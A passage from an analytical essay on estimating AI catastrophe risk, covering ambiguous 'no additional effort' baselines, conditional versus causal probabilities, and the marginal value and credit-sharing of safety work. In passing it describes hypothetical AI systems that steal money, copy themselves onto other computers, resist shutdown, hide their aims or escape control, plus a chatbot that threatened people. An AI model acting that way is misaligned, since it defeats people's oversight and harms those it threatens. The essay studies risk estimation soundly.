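relative to normal. If the amount stays constant while total computing power grows eightfold, safety's share falls from 5% to about 0.6%, and by the end researchers learn at 68% of the normal speed. Gan reports only the first row of the next table. The other two rows follow from his equations if capability advances on the same schedule and customers get the computing power that safety gives up.

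| Computing power for safety over the 18 months | Learning speed at the end | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% share, growing eightfold in amount | 100% | 75% |
| Amount frozen at its starting level | 68% | About 83% |
| None | 50% | About 94% |

The last row is the closest the model's normal settings come to a zero-effort baseline, but it still includes half the normal rate of learning. Some learning needs no dedicated computing power, and Gan's example is what a company finds out by studying the models its customers use. If that learning stopped too, the risk would be over 99%.

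The differences between these rows look modest because the risk is already close to its maximum, but removing the dedicated computing power roughly doubles the hazard, from 1.39 to 2.74. These differences depend on Gan's assumption about how learning responds to resources. A different curve would change the 83% and the 94% but not the 75%.

The three 75% figures reflect one small group's judgment about three different levels of effort, so they aren't independent support for one another. Greenblatt gives 75% for a world with almost no dedicated safety effort. Lifland gives it for a race in which companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and Gan uses it for a race in which they spend 5% of their computing power on safety. Greenblatt and Lifland are colleagues on *AI 2040*, and Gan took his figure from their organization's example, which didn't specify how much safety work full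 speed included.

Gan also examines a much larger effort, in which companies pause capability research for the first year and put all their computing power into safety research. They then develop AI on the original full-speed schedule, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so an eighth of it is enough for the capability research that would originally have needed half, and the rest can go to safety until development is finished. The risk is about 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the fitted value. Customers lose all service for two and a half years and about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

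With one set of assumptions about how dangerous AI is, a single model gives estimates from 8% to about 94%, depending on how companies divide their computing power. This range is wider than Greenblatt's or Lifland's, but it comes from the model's assumption that safety research reliably reduces every kind of danger. If some dangers don't respond to research at all, the 8% is far too low.

The timing of the danger also matters. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the last three months, when the systems are most capable and improving fastest. A year of extra research before then protects against nearly all of it. If most of the danger came early, a slow start would expose people to more of it while they were still learning. Gan assumed this pattern. It agrees with the AI Futures Project's view that the later part of the period is riskier, but there is no data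 to fit it to.

These risk estimates also leave out other countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a follower country that keeps racing while the leading country restrains its own companies. A monthly risk limit then lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the risk for the whole world. The limit slows the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. The AI Futures Project's 40% depends on the United States staying ahead of China, but Gan's result suggests that staying ahead may not be enough to make one country's restraint safe for everyone.

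An agreement between the two countries avoids that problem while it lasts. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that broke the agreement would need less and less time to pull ahead. In Gan's illustrative example, each side can afford enough monitoring to deter violations only until about month 19 of the pause, or month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The pause in *AI 2040*'s Plan A lasts five years, which by Gan's numbers would require considerably cheaper monitoring or stronger terms than his example assumes. Lifland's 28% depends on how likely he thought governments were to manage that.

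## When is a "no additional effort" baseline incoherent?

Greenblatt, Lifland and Gan each describe the worlds their numbers apply to, but a phrase such as "without additional safety effort" alone doesn't specify them. Occasionally such a baseline contradicts itself, so no possible world fits it. More often, it leaves out something the estimate depends on, and two people fill in the missing detail differently without noticing.

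### Effort that reacts to danger

Suppose someone estimates the risk of AI catastrophe by 2040 with safety effort frozen at its December 2026 level. In her scenario, AI systems grow far more capable, and during the 2030s some of them steal money, copy themselves onto other people's computers and resist being shut down. She has to explain why nobody responds with more safety effort. Normally, danger leads to more effort because it becomes visible, people recognize it, they decide to act, and they manage to do so. A frozen baseline assumes that at least one of these steps fails, and the risk depends on which.

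| Where the chain breaks | Why effort stays flat | What else comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger doesn't show | AI systems behave well until they can take control | The systems can hide their aims, so they are probably harder to stop |
| People misread the danger | Officials blame criminals or careless users | People may still correct the mistake later |
| People can't act on it | Companies and countries are afraid of falling behind | The race raises the risk in other ways too |
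| Nowhere in particular | The estimator simply assumes it | Nothing, since only effort differs from the expected world |

Her own scenario rules out the first row, because its systems misbehave openly. The other three remain possible.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, defends a mixture of the first two rows. It argues that a superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to stop it, so any early disaster would come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

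In his 2024 talk, Ord described a case where people saw a possible danger and did little about it. Some biologists make pathogens deadlier or more transmissible to study them. Ord says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether Covid escaped from a laboratory, yet this kind of research continues much as before.

Effort can even fall while danger rises. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. When it withdrew, experts had to leave the field, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war more likely. A baseline that held funding at its old level would have been too optimistic.

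The last row of the table is usually the best choice for a frozen baseline, because it changes the least. The estimator can say she is assuming that nobody adds to safety effort whatever happens, and that she doesn't think this is likely. If she thinks competition is what will keep effort flat, she should say that instead and include competition's other effects in her number. A narrower condition, such as "governments pass no new AI laws before 2040", is easier still to imagine, because it leaves companies, researchers and the public free to react to what they see.

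### Seeing no response and preventing one

Even the bare assumption of no additional effort can mean either that we observe nobody responding, which is evidence about the danger, or that something prevents a response, which is not. The two readings can give very different risks.

In an invented example, two worlds are equally likely. In the first, the danger is evident. The risk of catastrophe is 60% if nobody responds, but people respond 90% of the time. In the second, any danger is hidden. The risk is only 10% if nobody responds, and people respond 20% of the time.

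Now suppose an observer learns that nobody responded. This happens in the evident-danger world with probability 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, and in the hidden-danger world with probability 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The observer is therefore probably in the hidden-danger world, by odds of eight to one, and the risk is

(5% × 60% + 40% × 10%) ÷ 45% ≈ 16%.

If something prevents people from responding in both worlds, the absence of a response reveals nothing about which world it is. The risk is then

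0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

Statisticians write the first quantity as P(catastrophe | no response) and the second as P(catastrophe | do(no response)), where "do" means somebody brings the condition about. The function R(e) used earlier is of the second kind.

The case becomes stranger if a response halves the risk in either world, from 60% to 30% in one and from 10% to 5% in the other.

| What the estimator assumes | Risk |
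|---|---|
| Nobody is seen to respond | 16% |
| People are seen to respond | 25% |
| Nothing (a forecast) | 21% |
| Something prevents any response | 35% |
| Something guarantees a response | 17.5% |

Someone who compared only the first two rows would conclude that responding to the danger makes catastrophe more likely, although responding halves the risk in both worlds. Responses look harmful because people mostly respond when the danger is high, just as people who take strong medicine tend to be sicker than people who don't.

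The direction of the gap depends on whether the more dangerous world also looks more dangerous. Suppose the figures are swapped, so that the evident danger carries a 10% risk and the hidden one 60%, perhaps because the worst systems are good at appearing safe. The risk if something prevents responses is still 35%. But the risk if nobody is seen to respond rises from 16% to 54%, since a lack of response suggests that the danger is hidden, and the hidden danger is now the worse one. An optimist and a pessimist about deceptive AI could therefore disagree about whether years of inaction should lower or raise their estimates of the risk, even if they agreed on the effect of preventing responses.

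The phrases "if people were somehow unable to respond" and "if it turns out that nobody responded" distinguish the two readings more clearly. Estimators should also give the risk in each world separately if they can, since the 60% and the 10% are more informative than any average of them.

### Lowering a risk and learning that it was low

Ord draws a related distinction in his talk. Climate risk fell partly because people held emissions down and partly because of new evidence. The world is now heading somewhere between the two lowest of four standard greenhouse gas pathways, while many of the direst predictions assume the highest.

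The new evidence concerns climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the planet warms if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. For 40 years the likely range was about 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with roughly a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has now narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C. Ord calls this kind of fall in risk evidential, since nobody changed how the climate works.

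Learning that nobody responded to a danger can lower the estimated risk of catastrophe, even though the lack of response made catastrophe more likely. In the two-world case, the forecast is 21% before anyone knows whether people will respond. Learning that nobody did suggests that the danger is probably the hidden, milder kind, which by itself would lower the estimate to about 12%. But it also means that the world went without a response, which brings the estimate back up to 16%.

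If a few years pass without an AI disaster, safety work may have succeeded, or the systems may never have been as dangerous as people expected. Someone who can't tell these explanations apart can still update a forecast of what will happen, but has no clear way to update an estimate that holds safety effort at its 2026 level.

### What forecasters do with conditions

Real forecasters' answers mix evidence and effects in much the same way. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which future events would change their minds about AI, then turned the answers into 75 questions. Small groups estimated how likely some of these events were, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 if each one happened. The experts started from an average risk of 17% and the superforecasters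 from 0.25%.

| Event | Experts multiply their risk by | Superforecasters multiply theirs by |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, votes, housing or freedom of movement | 1.9 | 13 |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI | 1.5 | 0.8 |

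Only four to eight people answered each question, so a single answer can shift the average a lot. The figure of 13 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster whose estimate went from 0.1% to 10%.

The second event looks most like a "no additional effort" baseline, and applying its multiplier to the experts' 17% gives about 71%. That would be a poor estimate of the risk if politicians did nothing more, because the event also includes experts agreeing that alignment is very difficult, which would be alarming however much attention politicians paid. To isolate the effect of political neglect, the researchers would have needed to ask another question in which experts agreed that alignment was just as difficult but politicians paid more attention.

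The third event moved the two groups in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built any AGI. That inference is reasonable if we only observe that no aligned AGI exists, but it wouldn't follow if something had stopped people from aligning the AGI they built.

Warning signs can also raise or lower estimates of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, participants concerned about AI expected to lower their estimates after escalating AI accidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because society would react. The experts who were asked about AI taking away people's money or votes raised theirs. The first group apparently gave more weight to society's response and the second to the evidence of danger, though with so few people the difference may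 mean little.

Some forecasters' initial answers also broke a basic rule of probability by implying that extinction together with a particular event was more likely than extinction overall. The same rule provides a quick check on some "no additional effort" estimates. If a forecaster puts the overall risk at 5% and the chance that nobody will do anything more at 50%, her estimate of the risk given that nobody does can't be above 10%. If she says 35%, either she has made a mistake or she means the risk if something prevented people from acting, which the rule doesn't limit to 10%.

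Conditional prediction markets, where people bet on one event and get their money back unless another event occurs, have the same weakness. *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* illustrates it with an invented law that might boost sales of Crocs. Without the law, the chance of high sales is 5%. The law would add either 3 or 5 percentage points, with equal probability, but the president commissions a study to find out which and signs the law only if it would add 5. An accurate market would show a 10% chance of high sales if the law passes. If the president signed the law without the study, the chance would average 9%.

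If Congress passed only laws that had tested well, a market on the chance of AI catastrophe given a licensing law would likewise make the law look better than it is. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on the proposal to let prediction markets choose policies, concludes that conditional probabilities are the wrong quantity to use for choosing policies.

### Safety work that is part of the product

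Zero-effort baselines have a different problem, because some safety work also makes an AI system worth using. Ord describes a search chatbot, released by Microsoft in early 2023, that threatened revenge on a journalist and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Microsoft suppressed this behavior and ended up with a product that could seriously challenge Google. Suppressing it was safety work, but any company hoping to sell a search engine would have done the same.

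A system that misunderstands or ignores instructions has few customers. Someone who estimates risk without any of the work that prevents these failures can't assume that people would still put the system in charge of power grids and bank accounts.

Suppose the chance that people deploy advanced AI widely is 90% if companies do this work and 20% if they don't. Once AI is in wide use, the risk of catastrophe is 15% with the work and 50% without it. If there is no risk without wide use, the total risk is

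- with the work: 0.9 × 15% = 13.5%
- without it: 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

On these numbers, removing the work makes the world slightly safer, because hardly anybody uses the resulting systems. An estimator who reports 50% as the zero-effort risk assumes that people would still widely adopt systems that don't do what they are told, even though people adopted them because they did. This could happen, for instance if the faults appear only after adoption, but she has to state that assumption.

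The best way to make the baseline coherent is to remove only the safety work that companies wouldn't do for commercial reasons. That might include research on whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching, or preparations for containing a system that has escaped human control. Some work serves both commercial and safety purposes. Good security, for example, protects a company's trade secrets and also keeps dangerous models away from criminals. An estimator should therefore list the kinds of work she removes. A list also helps her avoid assuming that commercial motives cover everything. Customers will pay for an assistant that follows instructions today, but they can't easily tell whether it would still do so if it had the chance to seize power.

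### Baselines that change partway through an argument

Arguments for a high or low risk usually have several steps, and each step can rest on a different, unstated baseline. The table below shows an invented example. Its author takes the first probability from an essay about what AI systems would be like if nobody tried to align them, and the other two from her own expectations.

| Step | As she argues it | Zero effort throughout | Expected responses throughout |
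|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build systems with dangerous goals | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Tests fail to catch this before release | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| People fail to regain control afterwards | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | about 65% | 10% |

Her 20% is twice her actual forecast and less than a third of what she would estimate for a world with no safety effort. It could still be a legitimate estimate for a world where researchers give up on alignment but testers and emergency teams work as hard as she expects. But the later probabilities should change in that world too. Testers facing systems that nobody had tried to align might find faults more easily because the faults were so crude, or might be overwhelmed by the number of them.

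Writing the assumed level of effort next to each probability usually exposes the problem. The estimator should then choose one course of effort and go through the steps again, assuming that same course throughout.

The baseline can also change between a headline and the recommendation that follows it. In the late 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits and would misread the year 2000. An engineer who warned in 1998 that banks' systems would fail if nobody fixed them was giving a zero-effort estimate. That was a good reason for banks to hire programmers but a poor reason for families to withdraw their savings, because families needed to know how likely failure was after the programmers had done their work.

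*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests why experts are tempted to blur warnings and forecasts. It observes that climate scientists tend to be more conservative in their papers than in the popular media, and attributes this to a worry that predictions including society's response will defuse the public concern that drives that response. The essay also mentions Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how far society will adapt to a threat. Repeating a warning as a forecast produces this bias even if the person who first gave the warning was careful.

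### Additional for whom, and since when?

The meaning of "additional" depends on who says it and when. A minister who talks about the risk "without additional effort" may mean that parliament passes no new laws. The head of a company's safety team may mean that her team hires nobody else, and a foundation officer may mean that his foundation makes no new grants. Each of them leaves the other two free to act. The "us" in Bergal's original question to Shah had the same ambiguity.

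The meaning of "no additional effort" changes with the date, even when the same person uses it. Suppose a researcher says in 2023 that the risk is 30% without additional effort. By 2026, other people have done a good deal of safety work, which on her 2023 beliefs would have reduced the risk to 20%. If she still says "30% without additional effort" in 2026, she has become much more pessimistic, because she now sees a 30% risk even with that work done, but her audience will think nothing has changed.

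This is the easiest fault to repair, because it takes only a few words to replace "additional" with a group and a date ("if AI companies do no more than they were doing in December 2026").

### Should estimators give only forecasts?

Given these difficulties, an estimator might lead with a forecast, as Ord largely did. The estimator then doesn't have to explain why people fail to react, and can leave commercially useful safety work in place. A forecast can also be checked in principle, whereas a conditional estimate can't be checked if its condition doesn't come about. McCaslin and colleagues add that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for conditional forecasts, and that nobody knows whether such forecasts are accurate.

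Publishing a forecast can change what happens. Suppose the public reacts to a published risk of p so that the true risk becomes 40% − p/2. If an expert publishes 40%, people are alarmed and the true risk becomes 20%, whereas if the expert publishes 20%, people are reassured and it becomes 30%. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* treats this as a reason to make conditional predictions instead, since a figure that specifies society's response doesn't change when society responds.

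A reader of that essay replied that a stable forecast usually exists. In this example it is about 27%, because publishing 27% leads to a risk of 27%. The reply is correct whenever the true risk changes smoothly with the published one, but it can fail if people react to a threshold. If a government licenses AI only when the published risk is at least 25%, and licensing cuts the risk from 35% to 10%, no published number can be accurate. Publishing a number below 25% leads to a risk of 35%, and publishing 25% or more leads to a risk of 10%. Real governments rarely follow such strict rules, so this is a minor objection to forecasting AI risk.

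A more serious objection is that forecasts can mislead decision-makers. Medicine has dealt with this problem for years. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used records of 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, including some who later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis, they calculated several different ten-year risks of death.

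| Question | Risk | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody gets a transplant? | 59–62% | Risk if something prevents any response |
| How likely is death if transplants continue as in recent years? | 43% | Forecast |
| How likely is death before a transplant? | 34% | Chance that catastrophe comes before any response |

All three figures are correct for the same patient. The 43% is the best answer if she wants to know her prospects, but her doctor can't use it to judge how much a transplant would help, because it already includes the benefit of transplants that patients like her receive. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the first kind of figure should inform the decision to start a treatment.

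Using a forecast for the wrong purpose can make it false. Doctors in Britain use the QRISK calculator to estimate a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, national guidelines recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone above 10%. As Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) explain in *Treatment Drop-in*, this use of a score implicitly assumes that it gives the risk without treatment. But some of the people whose records are used to build such calculators start treatment later on, which lowers the scores. A patient whose untreated risk is 12% might therefore get a score of 9%. If her doctor doesn't prescribe statins because of that score, her risk is 12%, since the 9% allowed for the chance that she would be treated.

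A minister who rejects an AI law because the forecast risk is low could make the same mistake if the forecasters assumed the law would pass.

Forecasters can't really avoid conditional estimates. The 21% forecast in the two-world case combined the risk with a response, the risk without one, and the chance of each. Anyone who forecasts AI catastrophe and expects people to respond must have some view, however vague, of how much the response will help. Readers can't question that view if they are given only the forecast.

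The medical comparison has limits. To estimate the risk without transplants, van Geloven and colleagues needed to know why doctors chose some patients for a transplant over others, and they needed records of similar patients who did not get one. There are no records of worlds that did or didn't respond to dangerous AI, so estimators have to rely entirely on judgment. Even in medicine, five of 16 models for predicting death on dialysis did not explain how they dealt with transplants, which van Geloven and colleagues say leaves "risk numbers that cannot be interpreted".

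Their advice on patients who receive several treatments is probably the most useful part for AI. A researcher should normally treat most of the treatments as usual care, which continues as expected, and remove only the one that somebody is deciding about. A doctor considering statins wants to know what would happen without them if the rest of the patient's care stayed in place. Similarly, a government considering a licensing law needs to know the risk without that law if companies, researchers and other governments respond as they normally would. No one can choose to remove the world's entire safety effort or stop everybody from reacting to danger. Estimates that assume this can show how much depends on safety effort as a whole, but estimates are useful for decisions when they remove something a real person or institution could choose not to do.

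## How does the baseline change the value of further safety work?

A new grant, law or testing team adds to whatever else people are doing about AI risk. Its value is the harm it prevents on top of that:

value = V × [R(b) − R(b + d)]

Here b is the baseline, d is the extra effort, and V is how much better things would be without an AI catastrophe than with one. The term in brackets is the fall in risk, in percentage points. When d is small, the formula gives the marginal value.

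A headline number gives only R(b), not how much further work would lower the risk. Two advisers might both put the risk at 20% and still disagree about the value of a research grant. One thinks alignment is an engineering problem and expects the grant to lower the risk to 19%. The other thinks everything depends on whether governments can stop a race, and expects the grant to lower it only to 19.99%. The grant is worth a hundred times as much on the first adviser's beliefs as on the second's. A third adviser, who puts the risk at only 2% but expects the grant to lower it to 1.5%, should value the grant fifty times as highly as the second does.

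R(b) sets an upper limit on how much further safety work can reduce the risk, because risk cannot fall below zero. If the forecast is 12%, work beyond the expected effort can reduce the risk by at most 12 percentage points.

V depends on who is deciding. An American official who counted only American lives would count about 4% of the deaths in human extinction, so V would be about 25 times smaller than for someone who counted everyone. This is one reason to expect governments and companies to spend less on safety than the world would want, even if they estimate the risk correctly.

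### Two curves

The effect of changing the baseline depends on the shape of R. On a constant-fraction curve, each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. This would be roughly right if safety work were a series of independent tests, each catching a tenth of the dangerous systems that passed all the earlier ones. The marginal value of effort on such a curve is proportional to R, so further work is worth more when the baseline risk is higher.

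On an S-shaped curve, each unit of effort instead cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same share. At a risk of 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and cutting them by a tenth leaves 17.1 to 1, or a risk of about 94.5%. The marginal value of effort is proportional to R × (1 − R), where R is the risk, and is greatest when R is 50%. This product is 0.0475 at 95% and 0.25 at 50%, so the same effort is worth about a fifth as much at 95%.

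| Risk at the baseline | Points saved by cutting the risk by a tenth | Points saved by cutting the odds by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An S-shape is plausible if people have to solve several problems and failing at any one of them is fatal. With three independent problems, each 37% likely to be solved, the chance of survival is about 5%. Raising one of those probabilities by 10 points adds only 1.4 points to the chance of survival, because at least one of the other two problems will probably still go unsolved. If each is 79% likely to be solved, the chance of survival is about 49%, and the same improvement adds 6.2 points. Near the safe end of the curve, the value of further work falls again because little risk is left to remove.

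Gan's model, in which safety research removes a fixed fraction of the hazard, falls between the two. A unit of research that cut the hazard by a tenth would lower the risk by 1.7 percentage points from a baseline of 95%, 3.6 points from 50%, and 0.5 points from 5%.

People with low estimates can mostly ignore the choice of curve, since the columns nearly agree below about 12%. At 95% they differ by a factor of 18. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain could therefore consider further work extremely valuable or close to useless, depending on which curve they assume.

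Using the wrong baseline can also lead someone to overstate or understate the value of further safety work. The invented researcher from earlier estimated the risk at 60% with zero effort and 12% in her forecast. If she used the 60% to value a new grant, she would overstate its value by a factor of five on the constant-fraction curve and about 2.4 on the S-shaped one. A more pessimistic colleague might estimate 95% with zero effort and 50% in their forecast. If the colleague used the 95%, they would overstate the grant's value on the constant-fraction curve but understate it by a factor of five on the S-shaped one.

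A large program can be worthwhile even when its first unit of effort does not seem to be. On the S-shaped curve, 28 units of effort lower the risk from 95% to about 50%, an average of 1.6 points per unit, which is three times the reduction from the first unit. (On the constant-fraction curve, the same effort would lower the risk to about 5%.) A small donor and a government could therefore agree on everything about AI and still reach opposite conclusions about whether their own contribution is worthwhile.

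Nobody has measured which curve is more accurate. Greenblatt's estimates fall by 30 points between the two plans with the least political will and by 6 points between the two with the most, but moving from one plan to the next takes very different amounts of effort in the two cases, so the estimates don't show which curve is right.

### What Shah's numbers imply

Shah's original, very rough estimates of the risk were 10% with no longtermist action, 5% with the action he expected, and 3.3% to 4% with surprisingly much action. On these figures, all the longtermist work he expected would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, and a further push would lower it by another 1 to 1.7 points.

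A funder who took the 5 points as the value of further safety work would overstate that value by a factor of three to five. The 5 points estimate how much the risk would rise if all longtermists stopped working on safety.

These figures also bear on how quickly Shah expected returns to diminish. On a constant-fraction curve, if the expected work halves the risk, the same amount again would halve it again, to 2.5%. Shah's estimate for a further push stays above that. Either he imagined a push about a third to three-fifths the size of the work already expected, or he thought returns diminish faster than the curve implies. He didn't say how large the push was, so the figures are consistent with either explanation.

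Shah later raised the estimated risk to about 15% without longtermists and 9% with them, to account for sudden jumps in AI capability. This increased the value of all longtermist work only from 5 percentage points to 6. The baseline risk rose by half, but the share of it that longtermists could remove fell from 50% to 40%, presumably because people can do less about a jump that gives them no time to react.

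Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave figures that look the same as Shah's first two. He estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce this to 5%. But Shah's 5% is what he expected to happen, while Christiano's is what people could achieve if they tried. If Christiano didn't expect that effort by default, someone deciding whether to join it could help achieve his 5-point reduction, whereas most of Shah's reduction comes from work he already expected.

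Even the smaller figure can justify a lot of work. Shah told one commenter that the risk would be well below 1% in a world that cared properly about extinction, so the 10% risk he estimated was far higher than it should be. He gave this as his reason for working on AI alignment.

### When other people do less

The formula holds everyone else's effort fixed, but adding d often changes it. If others withdraw an amount w in response, risk falls by only R(b) − R(b + d − w).

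*Shapley values* (2019), an essay on measuring the effect of one contributor among several, includes a simple example of this displacement. The Against Malaria Foundation pays $1 million for bednets. If it hadn't, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, so the foundation adds only $500,000 worth. If the department spends the money it saved on something half as useful as nets, that is worth another $250,000, which brings the foundation's total effect to $750,000.

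Spending sometimes attracts other funding instead. If the foundation's $1 million persuades the Gates Foundation to move $400,000 into nets from something half as useful, the total effect is equivalent to spending $1.2 million on nets. Safety work could have either effect. A new testing institute might lead companies to cut their own testing, or its findings might alarm governments into spending more.

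Safety work on AI can also displace other efforts by reducing the danger, since people respond to problems they can see. In a hypothetical case, a government has a 50% chance of licensing advanced AI. The risk of catastrophe is 20% without licensing and 10% with it, so the overall forecast is 15%. A research program would cut both risks by a fifth, to 16% and 8%. If the chance of licensing stays at 50%, the forecast falls by 3 percentage points, to 12%.

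But the program also makes AI systems behave better in public, and with fewer scandals the chance of licensing falls to 30%. The forecast becomes 0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 8%, or 13.6%, so the program saves 1.4 points instead of 3. An estimate with government action frozen would miss this loss. An expected-response baseline would include it, provided the estimator recalculates the responses for the world with the program.

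### Why "without us" claims don't add up

A baseline that removes only one group's work is the right one for that group to use when deciding whether to stop, but it gives wrong results when several groups each use it to claim their share of the credit.

For example, a company might monitor its models while a government tests them. If either safeguard is enough to catch a dangerous model, the risk could be 40% with neither and 10% with one or both. Removing only the monitoring would leave the risk at 10%, and so would removing only the testing. Each safeguard therefore seems to be worth nothing when the other is in place, although together they lower the risk by 30 percentage points.

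If people need both safeguards because each covers dangers the other misses completely, the claims err in the opposite direction. Removing either one returns the risk to 40%, so each seems to be worth the full 30 points, and the two claims add up to 60 points.

| | Either safeguard is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with one | 10% | 40% |
| Risk with both | 10% | 10% |
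| Points lost by removing the company's monitoring | 0 | 30 |
| Points lost by removing the government's tests | 0 | 30 |
| Points lost by removing both | 30 | 30 |

If Shah estimates that longtermists reduce the risk by 5 points, and somebody else estimates that company safety teams reduce it by 8 and regulators by 6, the three together do not necessarily reduce it by 19. The combined effect could be lower or much higher. To estimate what happens when all three stop, an estimator has to remove all three at once.

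The same reasoning can excuse harm. *Shapley values* gives the example of ten people who separately copy and release GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with the first release doing all the damage. Each can say that the damage would have happened anyway. AI companies reason similarly when they say that slowing down would achieve nothing because their competitors would carry on. This may be true of each company separately even if slowing down together would achieve something.

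### Splitting the credit

The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result into shares that add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. When either safeguard is enough, the first to join saves 30 points and the second saves none. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets 15 points. When both are necessary, the second to join saves all 30, so each again gets 15.

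*Shapley values* recommends that donors use the Shapley value instead of the simple "without us" comparison. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so removing either one changes nothing, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If one organization has a job worth 100 units and three equally good applicants, removing any one applicant also changes nothing. The Shapley value gives the organization 75 units and each applicant about 8.

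Shapley values can also help people avoid poor joint choices. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund one project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate project worth 10. Each can claim all 15 units from the joint project, because it depends on both of them. That is more than 10, so both choose it, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. If they compared Shapley shares instead, each would get 7.5 units from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so they would choose the separate projects.

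Ord objected, in a comment on the essay, that the advice can be wrong once somebody has committed. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can either complete the project, producing 15 units, or spend her money elsewhere and produce 10. She should complete it, even though a simple calculation of Shapley shares still favors the other project. Ord suggested sharing credit only among people whose decisions are still open, and treating everyone else's decisions as fixed. Defenders replied that a correct calculation already does this. They also pointed out that a large funder's choices are rarely final, because other funders watch what it does each year and adjust.

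Joining in whenever your Shapley value is positive can also lead to too many people taking part. Imagine three laboratories that could each try a different approach to the same safety problem, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Solving it is worth 8 units, and each attempt uses resources worth 2. One or two attempts yield a net 2 units on average, but three yield only 1. Each laboratory's Shapley value is a third of a unit. If they all treat a positive share as reason enough to go ahead, the third attempt reduces the average net value by one unit. They would do better to agree that one of them will work on something else.

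For a decision about one safeguard, it is usually more direct to estimate the probability that the others will continue than to divide credit among all of them. If the company's monitoring is certain to continue, the government's tests are worth nothing. If there is a 20% chance that the company will drop it, the tests are worth 20% of 30 points, or 6. In that case, a minister deciding whether to pay for the tests should use 6, rather than the 0 from removing one safeguard or the Shapley value of 15.

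Shares of credit also depend on how one counts the contributors. In another example from the essay, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the state counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if the state counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, even though the charity did the same work. One could similarly count "AI companies" as one contributor or a dozen.

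Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept the Shapley value in principle but argue that donors never have enough information to use it. Applying it to ten AI safety groups would require a risk estimate for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of active groups, and there is rarely a good estimate for even one combination.

They mainly criticize what they call myopic marginalism, the habit of assuming that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one did. This assumption works for bednets but fails where little happens until effort reaches a threshold. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority of families had given it up. Someone measuring the results of early campaigns against it would have concluded that more campaigning was pointless.

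A treaty limiting AI development could have a threshold below which it achieves little. If only half of the necessary countries joined, it might add almost no safety, because development would move to the others. If the treaty needs exactly 100 units of diplomatic effort, the first 99 achieve nothing by themselves. But if the threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 100 units, each unit has a 1% chance of being the one that completes the treaty. Each unit's expected marginal value is then a hundredth of the treaty's full value, even though most units will turn out to have achieved nothing.

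### Jones's spending model

The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, specifies both the baseline and the curve. His starting point is the risk of extinction "with zero mitigation effort", which he sets at 1%, to be faced once, about ten years from now. Half of that risk can be removed. Spending an amount equal to one year of GDP removes half of the removable part, and the same amount again removes half of what remains:

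risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^x

where x is total spending, measured in years of GDP. This is a constant-fraction curve on top of a part of the risk that no spending can touch.

For V, Jones uses about $10 million per life, the figure American agencies apply when they judge safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. In the main case, he counts only people alive today. He compares the result with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

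| Assumption | Best spending each year, as % of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
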